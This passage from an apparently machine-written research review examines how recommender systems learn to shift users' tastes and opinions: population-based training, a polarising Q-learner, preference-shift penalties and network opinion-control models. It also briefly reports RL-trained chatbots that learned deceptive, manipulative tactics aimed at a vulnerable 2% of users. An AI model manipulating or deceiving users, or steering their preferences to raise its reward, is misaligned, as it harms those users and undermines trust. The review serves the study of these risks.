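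With ordinary training, learners almost never failed either test. Many failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, even though the reward stayed the same. At regular intervals, this procedure replaced the lowest-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the highest-scoring 20%. In the game, a learner that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once, and the procedure may copy it. From the next round on, it earns −0.5 while steady cooperators earn 0, so the procedure eventually replaces it with a copy of a cooperator. Failures were more common with large populations, which are more likely to contain a few cooperators by chance, and with short intervals, which allow more rounds of copying.

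To find out why this happened, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying step with REINFORCE, applied to the total reward over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only when an interval was longer than one round, so a longer interval is enough by itself to reveal the incentive.

They also tested Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer procedure. It settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs because its average rewards were misleading. A learner that habitually defects usually does so after another defection and receives −0.5, while one that habitually cooperates receives 0. On these averages cooperating looks at least as good, even though defecting earns half a point more in any given round. A recommender that can't observe taste could make a similar mistake if it showed gossip mostly to users whose tastes earlier gossip had already shifted. However, the researchers had given each learner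 an invented memory of a bad defection and set the previous move to "cooperate". Without these changes, Q-learning always learned to defect.

### Context swapping

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to the next copy after each round. If a learner cooperates in one copy, the extra point goes to the competitor that arrives there next. This lowers the cooperator's rank when the procedure decides which learners to duplicate.

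Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten learners with copying after every round, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. With swapping, Q-learning did not mostly cooperate in any run.

### A news site with ten kinds of reader

The larger experiment simulates a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often it visits, and a set of interests, which determine what it clicks. At each step one user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article in the top position, and the user clicks on an article. Two updates follow:

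loyalty ← loyalty + 0.03 × (interest in the top article)

interest in the top article ← interest in the top article + 0.003

The model then rescales that user type's interest vector to length 1. The loyalty update represents self-selection, in which people return to a site that shows them what they like. The interest update is based on the illusory truth effect, the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before.

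Krueger and colleagues train a small neural network as the recommender to predict clicks, and score it on accuracy. In their equations, the click depends only on the user's interests. Putting an article on top therefore can only change who comes back and what they like later, not whether they click now.

One experiment compared 20 learners with and without population-based training, in 20 matched trials. Each learner had its own copy of the same starting audience, and population-based training copied between learners every ten steps. With this training, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests changed sooner, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

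Accurate recommenders shift tastes anyway, so the extra shift could have been a by-product of the extra accuracy. To check this, Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with less change in users than ordinary training at accuracies below about 60% and with more change above that, as one would expect if only strong learners could exploit the incentive. The pattern held as long as the starting audience was fairly evenly mixed and the audience changed faster than its interests. Rescaling interests to length 1 would limit the most likely click to a probability of about 24%, too low for these accuracies, so the simulation probably included a scaling step that the published equations leave out.

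Context swapping failed in this simulation. It slowed learning under ordinary training and had no significant effect on the shifts under population-based training. Swapping works only while the copies of the environment stay alike. In the unit tests they do, because every copy always presents the same problem. The copies of the news site start out identical, but each learner changes its own audience's tastes. After a while, one copy may have mostly politics readers and another mostly sports fans, so a learner that moves between them needs different predictions in each.

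*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* ran its recommendation test, described earlier, in this environment. The interest update alone would keep changing users' preferences, even if the recommender had no incentive to steer them.

### Polarising users with the other side's posts

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a learner that was meant to plan ahead. It recommends 30 political posts in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns 1 point per click. Its discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last post counts almost as much as a click on the first. Each of the five users has a starting probability of clicking on posts from each source.

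| User | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Tastes change by a single rule, which Kasirzadeh and Evans took from research suggesting that posts from the opposing side can make people more partisan. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the probability of clicking on left-wing posts changes to

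θ_left ← min(p · θ_left, 0.75)

where p is a random "polarisation factor" whose average is above 1. The mirror image applies to right-wing users. Nothing changes the centrist.

The recommender isn't told which user it has. Its state consists of six counts: the number of posts shown from each source and the number of clicks on that source's posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the simplest form of Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every pair of state and action.

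Over 10,000 test episodes per user, the trained policy had three phases. With a left-wing user, it spent most of the first quarter of the episode showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, when the user had become more likely to click, it showed mostly left-wing posts. The policy reversed this pattern for right-wing users and gave the centrist user recommendations that matched their initial tastes.

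Kasirzadeh and Evans report no training run with fixed tastes, which is the comparison their definition of exploitation calls for. The centrist is a partial control, because the centrist's tastes are fixed and the polarising phase is missing there. It is also hard to see why the policy would show a left-wing user a run of right-wing posts after identifying the user's leaning, except to shift the user's tastes.

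The same phases appeared with four users absent from training, including one with a 0.5 chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 0.05 chance of clicking on posts from the other sources. This is not very surprising, because the policy responds to click counts, and new users produce counts similar to those of the training users.

Whether showing right-wing posts first increases total clicks depends on the polarisation factor, p. Suppose that p is always 1.1 and the recommender already knows that it has the strong-left user. Showing only left-wing posts yields 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts raise the user's click probability for left-wing posts to the cap of 0.75, so starting with them yields an average of 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 clicks. If p were always 1.02, even one right-wing post would lower the average total. The break-even value of p is about 1.026.

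The model also assumes that users never leave. When p is 1.1, steering would be unprofitable if each right-wing post had a 7% chance of driving the user away permanently.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude baseline that recommends at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with the source that has the best click rate so far. They plot the rewards without listing the figures, but the two policies earned similar amounts. They consider this similarity a further cause for concern, because the learner kept converging on polarisation, over several rounds of retraining, when less manipulative policies did about as well. But the baseline also causes some polarisation. About a third of its ten random posts come from the opposing source, which raises a partisan user's click probability by accident, and the baseline then benefits from the rise. A policy that always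 showed users posts from their own side would have been a cleaner comparison.

This kind of Q-learning provably converges to the optimal policy, given enough training. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose it for that reason, since a deep neural network might have converged to a harmless policy even though a more rewarding one existed. The experiment therefore shows the best policy in this small simulation, but it is weak evidence about whether the deep networks that platforms use would find such a policy among millions of items.

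### Judging a recommender by tastes it did not create

Engagement alone doesn't reveal steering, so *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) added other measures to detect it. The paper predates Carroll and Foote's work on influenceable reward functions.

In their simulation, tastes and items are both directions on a circle, like compass bearings. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the user's taste and the chosen item, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. The recommender offers a slate with a particular mix of items. The user picks item x with probability proportional to

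(share of x in the slate) × e^(β × engagement with x)

The number β measures how consistently users pick what they like. It is 1 for a user whose taste is at 80° and 4 for a user at 270°. If the platform offered an even mix of everything, engagement would average about 0.45 for a user at 80° and about 0.86 for a user at 270°, so users at 270° are worth more to the platform. All users start near 130°, which is much closer to 80° than to 270°.

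Simulated users expect the next slate to resemble the last one, but with the most common items even more common, so their tastes tend to drift towards ones that such a slate would satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

A platform wouldn't know the rule, so they trained a model to infer it from slates and choices alone. A neural network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next taste. The choice formula above, which they assume the platform knows, converts this distribution into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate. They train the network by comparing these predictions with the actual picks. The platform can then forecast the effects of a new recommender by sampling a simulated pick, adding it to the history and repeating.

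The data consisted of 10,000 simulated histories of ten picks each. The network estimated tastes on histories held back from training almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rule. It also reproduced how tastes would drift under a completely random recommender, which had produced none of the data. The extrapolation was fairly small, because half of the histories came from a recommender that offered the same even mix 80% of the time.

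### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues list changes in taste that they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, rather than trying to define a good change. They flag any recommender whose effects differ greatly from these. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial taste. The other is the "natural" shift, which is how the user's taste would develop under the random recommender. They use this as a proxy for how taste would develop without a recommender, because no log records that.

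The distance between a recommender's effect and a safe shift is

D = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe ]

where x_t is the item the user picks, u_t is the user's taste at that moment and u_t^safe is the taste the user would have had under the safe shift. The distance is large when people enjoy what they are shown only because the recommender has changed them. Subtracting the distances from total engagement gives an objective that adds up three scores for each item, one by the user's current taste, one by the initial taste and one by the natural taste. In the experiments all three had equal weight.

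Carroll and colleagues trained myopic recommenders with γ = 0 and long-horizon ones with γ = 0.99. The table gives the totals when training and measurement both used the true rule for tastes.

| Recommender | By current taste | By initial taste | By natural taste | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
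| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one and moved almost everyone to the region around 270°. A user whose taste moved from 130° to 270° would rate an item at 270° as 1, but would initially have rated it −0.77. Judged by users' initial tastes, the recommendations had no net value. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. Under random recommendations, tastes mostly drifted the other way, towards 80°.

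With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's score by initial taste rose to 6.21. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop in engagement as slight, but it fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the unpenalised myopic recommender's engagement. Few platforms that treat a gain of a tenth of a percent as meaningful would accept that loss. Smaller weights on the two safe shifts would presumably reduce both the loss and the protection. The sum in the last row is high, as expected, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it.

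A platform would have to train and measure with the learned model of tastes, so Carroll and colleagues tested that too. The penalised long-horizon recommender trained this way still had a much higher true sum than the unpenalised one, 15.52 against 3.36. When they also used the learned model for measurement, the ranking stayed the same but the gap shrank. The unpenalised recommender's estimated sum was 7.17, more than twice the true value, and its estimated score by natural taste was 1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. These errors made steering look less harmful than it was. They may have arisen because the steered users ended up with tastes that were rare in the training data.

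The method also depends on knowing how users choose. The network still predicted tastes fairly well when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong choice formula. Worse formulas led to worse predictions of users' actual picks, so a platform could compare candidate formulas by their prediction error. It could not check the predicted tastes this way, because it never observes users' tastes.

### When the incentive is built in

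The researchers designed all three experiments so that a recommender would earn more reward by changing users. Carroll and colleagues say they chose their set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on this incentive, and Krueger and colleagues stress that users in their news environment change "by construction". The size of the shifts in these simulations therefore doesn't indicate how large they would be on a real platform.

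The learners' behaviour is more informative, though to varying degrees. When Q-learning is certain to find the best policy eventually, the three-phase strategy follows from the polarisation rule. Carroll and colleagues' recommenders were neural networks without such a guarantee, yet each took less than 30 minutes to train on a laptop. Steering is evidently easy to learn when a session is short and only six slates are available. To speed up training, the researchers also gave the networks exact statistical estimates of each user's taste, which a platform wouldn't have. The results of Krueger and colleagues' unit tests are the least predictable of the three, because the designers had set the learners to ignore future rewards and ordinary training did make them do so. These results are good evidence that changing the training procedure can undo a short horizon.

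None of the experiments reproduces the conditions that would make steering hard on a real platform. Recommendations have quick, lasting effects on users, nothing outside the platform influences them, and in the two long-horizon experiments users cannot leave. Steering would be much harder to learn if the effects were faint and slow, like those discussed in the previous section.

Other assumptions about users can lead to different conclusions. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a user with an innate opinion between −1 and 1. A user who always clicks can drift far from that innate opinion. One who gradually uses the service less drifts back, and one who cuts back only when the drift exceeds a chosen limit can stay within that limit and still click at a moderate rate. If real users behaved like this, a recommender that shifted their opinions too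 far would lose clicks. But a user who cares much more about content than about drift does best by always clicking, so this deterrent depends on users noticing the drift and minding it.

De Pasquale and colleagues assume passive users. In their simulation of 100 people over 30 steps, the recommender always shows content that matches a user's current opinion, and opinions move to the extremes. Mixing in other viewpoints at random prevents this but lowers engagement. The drop in engagement follows directly from their assumption that only agreement makes people engage. If users also enjoyed variety, the same mixing could raise engagement. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) makes the general point that modelling choices critically affect the results of such simulations.

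### Users played by language models

Newer simulations use a language model to play the user, so they don't need an equation for taste. The model receives a written profile, a memory of past choices and a list of recommendations, and responds as that person might. Any change in taste then comes from how the model interprets the user's history.

*SimUSER* (2025) directly tests whether such users' tastes change. Fifty simulated users browsed a film service that recommended only action and horror. After 5, 20 and 50 pages, they rated 500 randomly selected films. Their ratings of action and horror rose, mainly after more than 20 pages, and their ratings of very different genres tended to fall. No one had programmed this shift, so it is less contrived than those in the three experiments above. It matches a known effect in people, who often come to like what they see repeatedly. But a language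 model that has just processed 50 pages of action and horror may rate those genres highly for reasons that have little to do with how people form tastes, and *SimUSER* calls for validation on other data. The recommender in this test was also fixed, so it did not learn to shift tastes.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these simulations. It used 5,000 simulated shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys, starting from the purchase histories of real Amazon customers. In each of 15 cycles, every shopper picked one item from a list, and the recommender then retrained on the new picks. Periodically, a language model reviewed each shopper's whole history and rewrote the shopper's profile, keeping the original profile as an anchor.

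The range of products each shopper saw narrowed more slowly under two generative recommenders than under two conventional models that predict the next item. Larger generative models kept more variety. Item codes built from patterns in shared purchase histories led to more narrowing than codes built from the meaning of item descriptions. Yang and colleagues measured exposure but not how far the shoppers' tastes moved, and the anchor may have limited any movement. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) also measures the variety of videos rather than taste, and its simulated users read text about each video instead of watching it.

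None of these three simulations with richer users tested whether a recommender learns to steer tastes. Such a test would need to train the recommender on long-run reward with these users and measure their tastes separately from their clicks.

In the closest experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train chatbots to earn approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The chatbots reliably learned manipulative or deceptive tactics. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. This resembles the profiling phase of the political recommender, but the learner is far more capable and lacks the guarantee that comes with simple Q-learning. However, the chatbots were rewarded for winning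 approval, and manipulating a user to get it need not change the user's tastes. The finding about the vulnerable 2% suggests that a platform could miss steering if it looked only at averages over all users.

Users simulated by a language model pose a problem that hand-written ones don't. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that an experiment on them is really an observational study, because the model may simulate a different person when the AI agent they talk to behaves differently. In some of its tests, simulated users with a given age and sex asked an agent to recommend a book or a film, and the researchers varied the agent's instructions. They then questioned the users about traits the prompt had left open, such as income, education and religion, and treated these as possible confounders. In a test of steering, two recommenders that seem to leave the same user with different tastes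 might in effect have been talking to two different users.

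## Effects that spread through the network

In most of the simulations so far, one user's tastes had no effect on anyone else's, but on many platforms people follow and talk to one another. If Ben starts watching boxing videos and keeps mentioning them, Ana may come to like boxing too, even if the recommender never shows her any. Her taste itself would change, whereas the spillover through shared vectors changes only the recommender's estimate of it.

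A platform can affect this process through the content it shows and the contacts it suggests. Most research on the subject represents taste as an opinion, a number ranging from strongly against something to strongly in favour of it.

### Suggested contacts

Features such as Facebook's "People You May Know" also predict links, but between two users instead of a user and an item. A common rule is to suggest a friend of a friend.

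In *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this rule in a simulated network that starts with 100 people in two equal communities and gains five newcomers at every step. Newcomers meet random members, link more readily to those who resemble them, and then link to some friends of their new friends. For a limited period, a recommender also suggests contacts to everyone, and people accept half the suggestions.

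The researchers measured inequality in the number of contacts with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has equally many and approaches 1 when a few people have nearly all of them. While the friend-of-friend suggestions ran, inequality was lower than in the same network without them. After the suggestions stopped, inequality rose sharply and ended up higher than in the network without them.

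For example, in a made-up network of 100 members, half have 10 contacts and half have 30. Suggestions give everyone 20 more contacts and then stop. Later, 100 newcomers each link to 10 of the original members, which adds 10 contacts to each original member.

| Gini coefficient | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| When suggestions stop | 0.25 | 0.13 |
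| After newcomers join | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The suggestions narrow the relative gap among the original members, who go from 10 and 30 contacts to 30 and 50. But newcomers never get the extra 20, so the original members become a well-connected elite. As the simulated network grew, this elite became a smaller share of it. The delayed rise shrank when people dropped an old contact for each suggested one they accepted, because suggestions then didn't increase anyone's total. A platform that kept the feature on would give newcomers extra contacts too, so it might avoid the sharpest part of the rise.

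Suggested links also lead to other links. If the recommender connects Ana with Chloe, a newcomer who befriends Ana can meet Chloe through her. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the share of these indirect links grew the longer the recommender ran and did not fall after it stopped. When they reran the simulation without indirect links, the network returned faster to the course it would have taken without a recommender. For a controller, the value of a link therefore includes the later links it makes possible.

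The effects also depend on the recommendation rule. Friend-of-friend suggestions weakened people's tendency to link within their own community, while suggestions based on similar characteristics strengthened it and raised inequality from the start.

### Links and opinions that change together

People's characteristics never change in that simulation. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, let opinions change along with the links. At each step, every user accepts one suggested contact and drops an existing one at random. Then all users update their opinions:

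x_i ← 0.99 · x_i + 0.1 · (average of tanh(0.3 · x_j) over i's contacts j)

The function tanh keeps each contact's influence between −1 and 1, however extreme that contact is. In a group that agrees, a mild opinion grows by about 2% per step and eventually settles near 9.95 on a scale that ends at 10, so consensus in this model is extreme. With random suggestions, everyone in a connected network ends up close to the same end of the scale.

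The recommender draws each user's new contact with probability

ρ · (similarity of opinions) + (1 − ρ) · (similarity of contacts)

where the second similarity depends on how many contacts two people share. Further settings determine how strongly the recommender favours the most similar candidates. When it favours them strongly enough, opposing camps form at any value of ρ. Matching by opinion splits the network into two camps of about equal size with no links between them. Matching by shared contacts needs a stronger preference to split the network, and it produces one large majority and many small isolated groups.

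The least extreme opinions came from a mixture that gave more weight to opinion but included a weak preference for shared contacts. The two camps then stayed connected, which moderated both. If two equal camps hold opposite opinions and a fifth of everyone's contacts are in the other camp, opinions settle at about 5.6 under the update rule, instead of 9.95. If more than a third of contacts were in the other camp, the two camps couldn't persist.

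Dantas Franco and colleagues averaged these results over 50 simulation runs for each setting and used no data on real users. They deliberately chose an opinion rule under which only changes in the links can cause polarisation, so the model can't show how much of the polarisation on a real network comes from suggested contacts.

A different opinion rule leads to a different conclusion about friend-of-friend suggestions. Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco (2023), in *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization*, use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of social influence. Each person has a fixed innate opinion s and expresses an average of it and their contacts' expressed opinions:

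z_i = (s_i + Σ z_j) / (1 + number of contacts)

At each step, about a tenth of the links disappeared and the same number of new ones formed. Polarisation rose substantially only when people tended to cut links to those they disagreed with and the new links came from friend-of-friend suggestions. When either process was random, polarisation stayed low. It also stayed low with both processes in a dense random network of 1,000 people with about 100 contacts each, because nearly everyone there was a friend of a friend, so the suggestions were effectively random.

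Friend-of-friend suggestions thus brought communities together in one simulation and helped to separate them in another, probably because only the second let people cut links over disagreement. Bhalla and colleagues also prove that removing a link between people who disagree strongly and adding one between people who disagree little raises the sum of polarisation and disagreement in the network. Links that people never cut, such as those to relatives, had a large moderating effect in the simulations even when they made up a few percent of the total.

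The recommenders in all three studies follow fixed rules and do not learn from reward, so any polarisation they cause is a side effect rather than a result of learning to steer users.

### Planning for a connected audience

*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) compares a myopic recommender with one that plans ahead. Both choose a single item at a time for the whole audience, as a television channel does. Opinions range from 0 to 1 and follow a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model in which the recommender acts as an extra contact. The cost at each step is the sum of the squared distances between the item's position and the users' opinions, so a lower cost means more engagement.

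The myopic recommender always shows the average opinion. The planner looks 50 steps ahead and uses the exact influence people have on one another. In 1,000 random networks of 20 users, the planner did better every time, but it performed only slightly better and shifted opinions only slightly more.

A network designed to include a stubborn radical gave a very different result. Five users started with opinions between 0.59 and 0.83. A sixth, the radical, had an opinion of 0, never changed it, and had no direct influence on the others. The planner's long-run cost was 57% lower than the myopic recommender's, and it shifted opinions 24.9% more on average. One item can't suit both the radical and the moderates, so the planner pulled the moderates towards the radical. In effect, this gave the radical an influence that the social network did not. The myopic recommender did the same, but less strongly.

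Sprenger and colleagues prove that both recommenders lead to stable opinions, and they give a condition under which the two end states are the same. The 57% and 24.9% come from one simulated network. Sprenger and colleagues think a real platform probably couldn't achieve such gains, because it would have to know how stubborn the radical is. The pull towards the radical also depends on showing everyone the same item, whereas a personalised recommender could show the radical something else.

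### Opinion control with several goals

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, study personalised recommendations on several topics, with an objective that includes more than engagement. Let x_ik be user i's opinion on topic k, b_ik the user's inner belief, and u_ik the position of the content that the recommender shows. The opinion then changes at the rate

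Σ_j w_ij (x_jk − x_ik) + a_i (b_ik − x_ik) + (u_ik − x_ik) + (Σ_h c_kh x_ih − x_ik)

The opinion moves in response to four influences, in the order of the formula:

- the opinions of the user's contacts, with weights w_ij
- the inner belief, with a strength a_i called anchoring
- the recommendation
- the user's own opinions on related topics, as when a view on climate change affects a view on fuel taxes

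Without recommendations, opinions settle at a resting point e. The recommender aims to minimise a total cost over an infinite future, without discounting. The table gives each part of the cost for one user and one topic. The last part comes from an extended version of the model in Mariano and Frasca (2026), *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*.

| Part | Formula | Effect |
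|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −w_eng · x · u | Rewards content on the user's side of the issue, especially if both content and opinion are strong |
| Polarisation | w_pol · x² | Penalises opinions far from neutral |
| Deviation | w_dev · (x − e)² | Penalises moving the user away from the resting point |
| Effort | w_eff · u² | Penalises strong or frequent recommendations |
| Exposure difference | w_exp · (u_i − u_j)² | Penalises showing very different content to two people who are in contact |
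| Mismatch | w_mis · (u − x)² | Penalises content far from the user's current opinion |

The polarisation term measures how extreme opinions are, not how much people disagree, so it penalises a population united behind an extreme view more than one divided into two camps with mild views.

### When engagement has too much weight

Whether this objective leads to sensible recommendations depends on the weights. Mariano and Frasca prove that the problem is well behaved if

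min w_dev + min w_pol + min w_mis > (max w_eng + 2 · max w_mis)² / (4 · (min w_eff + min w_mis))

where the minima and maxima are over all users and topics. Standard control theory then guarantees a unique optimal policy that keeps opinions stable. For one user with no mismatch term, the condition reduces to

w_dev + w_pol > w_eng² / (4 · w_eff)

With a deviation weight of 0.5, a polarisation weight of 0.5 and an effort weight of 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is w_eng²/4. The engagement weight must therefore stay below 2.

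To see where this limit comes from, suppose that the user's resting point is neutral, so e = 0. The cost at any moment is then

x² − w_eng · x · u + u²

For a given opinion x, the recommendation with the lowest immediate cost is u = (w_eng/2) · x, which gives a cost of (1 − w_eng²/4) · x². At an engagement weight of 1.5, this is about 0.44x², so extreme opinions have a high cost even with the best immediate recommendation. At a weight of 3, it is −1.25x², so extreme opinions produce a reward, which quadruples when the opinion doubles.

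In this example, adding a mismatch penalty of any size leaves the limit at 2. At a weight of 2, the optimal recommendation exactly matches the user's opinion, so the penalty is zero.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a user has an anchoring strength of 1, an inner belief of 0 and an opinion on only one topic. The opinion then changes at the rate u − 2x, so the recommender can hold it in place by always showing u = 2x. This earns a reward of (2w_eng − 5) · x² at every moment. If the engagement weight is above 2.5, the reward is positive, and the recommender can collect an unlimited total by holding the user at an extreme opinion forever. No policy is optimal in this case, because a more extreme opinion would always earn more. If the weight is between 2 and 2.5, the optimal policy for this user still brings the opinion back to neutral, even though the condition no longer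 guarantees it.

### Runaway opinions and unreachable optima

Mariano and Frasca construct five examples of what can go wrong outside the condition. In one of them, the recommender can approach the lowest possible cost but never reach it. On the topic that causes the problem, the opinion changes at the rate u − 3x, and the cost at each moment is 3x² − 4xu + u². Showing u = 3x holds the opinion in place at no cost. Slightly weaker content, u = (3 − ε) · x, lets the opinion fade slowly towards neutral, and the total cost comes to

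−(1 − ε/2) · x₀²

where x₀ is the initial opinion. With x₀ = 1, the total is −0.95 for ε = 0.1 and −0.995 for ε = 0.01. A slower fade is always better. But if the opinion never fades at all, the total is 0. Whatever policy the recommender follows, it could do better by waiting a little longer.

An optimal policy can also exist but make opinions grow without limit. A simplified version of another of their examples has an engagement weight of 5, an effort weight of 1, and deviation and polarisation weights that add up to 6.25. The cost at each moment is then (2.5x − u)², which is never negative. The recommender keeps it at zero by always showing content 2.5 times as strong as the user's opinion. For the user with an anchoring strength of 1, content twice as strong as the opinion would hold it in place, so content 2.5 times as strong makes it grow forever. The objective penalises deviation and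 polarisation, but the engagement reward exactly cancels the penalties.

A third example has ten users, all in contact with one another. Under the optimal policy, their average opinion on one topic grows without limit, while the differences between them stay bounded. Influence between contacts reduces disagreement but does not stop a drift that everyone shares. A platform that monitored only disagreement would miss this kind of radicalisation.

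In a fourth example, an optimal policy again exists but lets an opinion grow without limit. In the fifth, people's inner beliefs add a constant pull. A fixed adjustment to the recommendations would usually correct for this, but no such adjustment exists here.

These failures are proven mathematically for a model that allows opinions and recommendations of any strength. On a scale with fixed ends, an opinion that grows without limit in the model would presumably stop at one end. The model also assumes that the network never changes and that the recommender has access to all of it and to everyone's opinions. Mariano and Frasca acknowledge that a platform would have to estimate the network and the opinions from sparse and noisy data.

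Their later paper, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), keeps to the condition. They first calculate the best equilibrium for everyone's opinions and then a policy that brings opinions there. The optimal recommendation for one user may depend on the opinions of the entire network, so they also design policies that use only some users' opinions but perform somewhat worse.

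### Learning the network from clicks

A platform sees clicks, not opinions. Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, designed a recommender for this situation. Its objective is to minimise

−(expected clicks) + weight × (polarisation)

once opinions have settled. Opinions run from −1 to 1. The polarisation penalty is zero between −0.5 and 0.5 and grows with the square of the distance outside that range.

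The recommender holds its recommendations fixed for a period while it collects clicks, and then updates them in three stages:

- A neural network estimates each user's opinion from the user's click rate and the recommendations.
- A Kalman filter, a standard method for revising estimates as noisy measurements arrive, estimates how much a recommendation to one user changes the opinion of every other user.
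- The recommender uses both estimates to adjust all recommendations slightly in the direction that lowers the cost.

The second stage takes the network into account. If Ben strongly influences Ana and Chloe, the recommender can factor in that an extreme item shown to Ben will also affect them.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that, on average, the recommendations get close to a local optimum, where small changes bring no further improvement. This optimum may not be the best one overall. How close they get depends on the errors in the estimates. The theorem assumes that opinions settle quickly whenever the recommendations stay fixed.

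They tested the design in 50 simulation runs with 15 users, whose opinions followed the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Eight users were more likely to click on extreme content that agreed with them. For example, a user of this type with an opinion of 0.8 clicks on an item at 0.8 with probability 0.82 and on an item at 1 with probability 0.90. The other seven preferred content close to their own opinion.

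The network-aware recommender achieved about 1.3% more engagement and a polarisation cost about 9.3% lower than a version that treated each user as isolated. Both versions penalised polarisation, so these figures measure the benefit of using network information, not the engagement a platform would lose by starting to penalise polarisation. In a separate test, increasing the weight on polarisation reduced it without a large loss of clicks. The researchers attribute this to the seven users who were happy with moderate content, and they expect a larger loss if all users preferred extreme content.

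The design uses only clicks once it is running, but training its neural networks also requires users' opinions. The data came from 375 simulated training cases and 125 test cases. In each case, every user saw content at a fixed random position for 100 steps and then reported their opinion. Few platforms could run such an experiment on real people. The influence estimates would also be hard to scale up, because 15 users require 225 of them and a million users would require a trillion.

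### Comparing the models with real networks

Researchers have tested these models against data on network structure more than against data on opinion change. Bhalla and colleagues applied their rules for adding and cutting links to a random network, which brought the number of contacts per person and the frequency of triangles (three people who all know one another) closer to those in real social networks. This supports the rules for links, but many other rules could produce similar networks, and the comparison did not include measured changes in opinion. Dantas Franco and colleagues cite experimental evidence for one part of their opinion rule, the limited influence of people with extreme views. The studies of opinion control by Sprenger, Chandrasekaran, Mariano and their colleagues rely on theorems and simulated users.

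Evidence from platforms is mixed on whether suggesting contacts favours popular users. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of Twitter before and after it introduced "Who to Follow" in 2010, in which the most popular users gained the most connections. They also cite a comparison on Flickr and Tumblr, where suggested links were more diverse than spontaneous ones and less biased towards popular users.

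A network changes even without a recommender, so a before-and-after study counts some natural changes as effects of the suggestions. In one simulation, this method roughly doubled the apparent effect of friend-of-friend suggestions on clustering, meaning how often a person's contacts also know one another. For suggestions based on similarity, it got the direction of the effect wrong.

A/B tests avoid this problem but have another, because people in the test group are connected to people in the control group. Zhang and colleagues ran simulated A/B tests in which they knew the true effects. Even with a correction for these connections, the tests overestimated how much similarity-based suggestions increased links within communities and underestimated the effect of friend-of-friend suggestions on clustering. The estimates generally got worse over time.

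The same problem could affect a test of steering. Suppose a new recommender raises its users' interest in gossip by 10 points, and conversations with those users raise their control-group friends' interest by 4 points. The measured shift would be only 6 points.

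## Recommenders designed to move users toward chosen items

Proactive recommenders, also called influential recommenders, are designed to shift a user's taste. In most of the systems discussed so far, such a shift is a side effect or a way to earn more engagement. Here, the designer picks an item that a user wouldn't currently choose and builds a recommender to lead the user to it. The idea is older than the current methods. *Trajectory-Based Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) credits earlier work with the concept of driving a user towards "a target area of the item space".

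### Influence paths

Zhu, Ge and colleagues (2022) presented the best-known early system in *Influential Recommender System*. In their example, Eric has watched *Inception* and *The Matrix*, and the platform wants him to watch *The Notebook*, a romance. Another fan of *The Matrix* went on to watch *The Abyss*, *The Terminator* and *Avatar*, so Eric will probably accept those. *Avatar* has a love story and the same director as *Titanic*, and a third user's history links *Titanic* to *The Notebook*. Zhu, Ge and colleagues call the sequence of films between Eric's history and the target an influence path.

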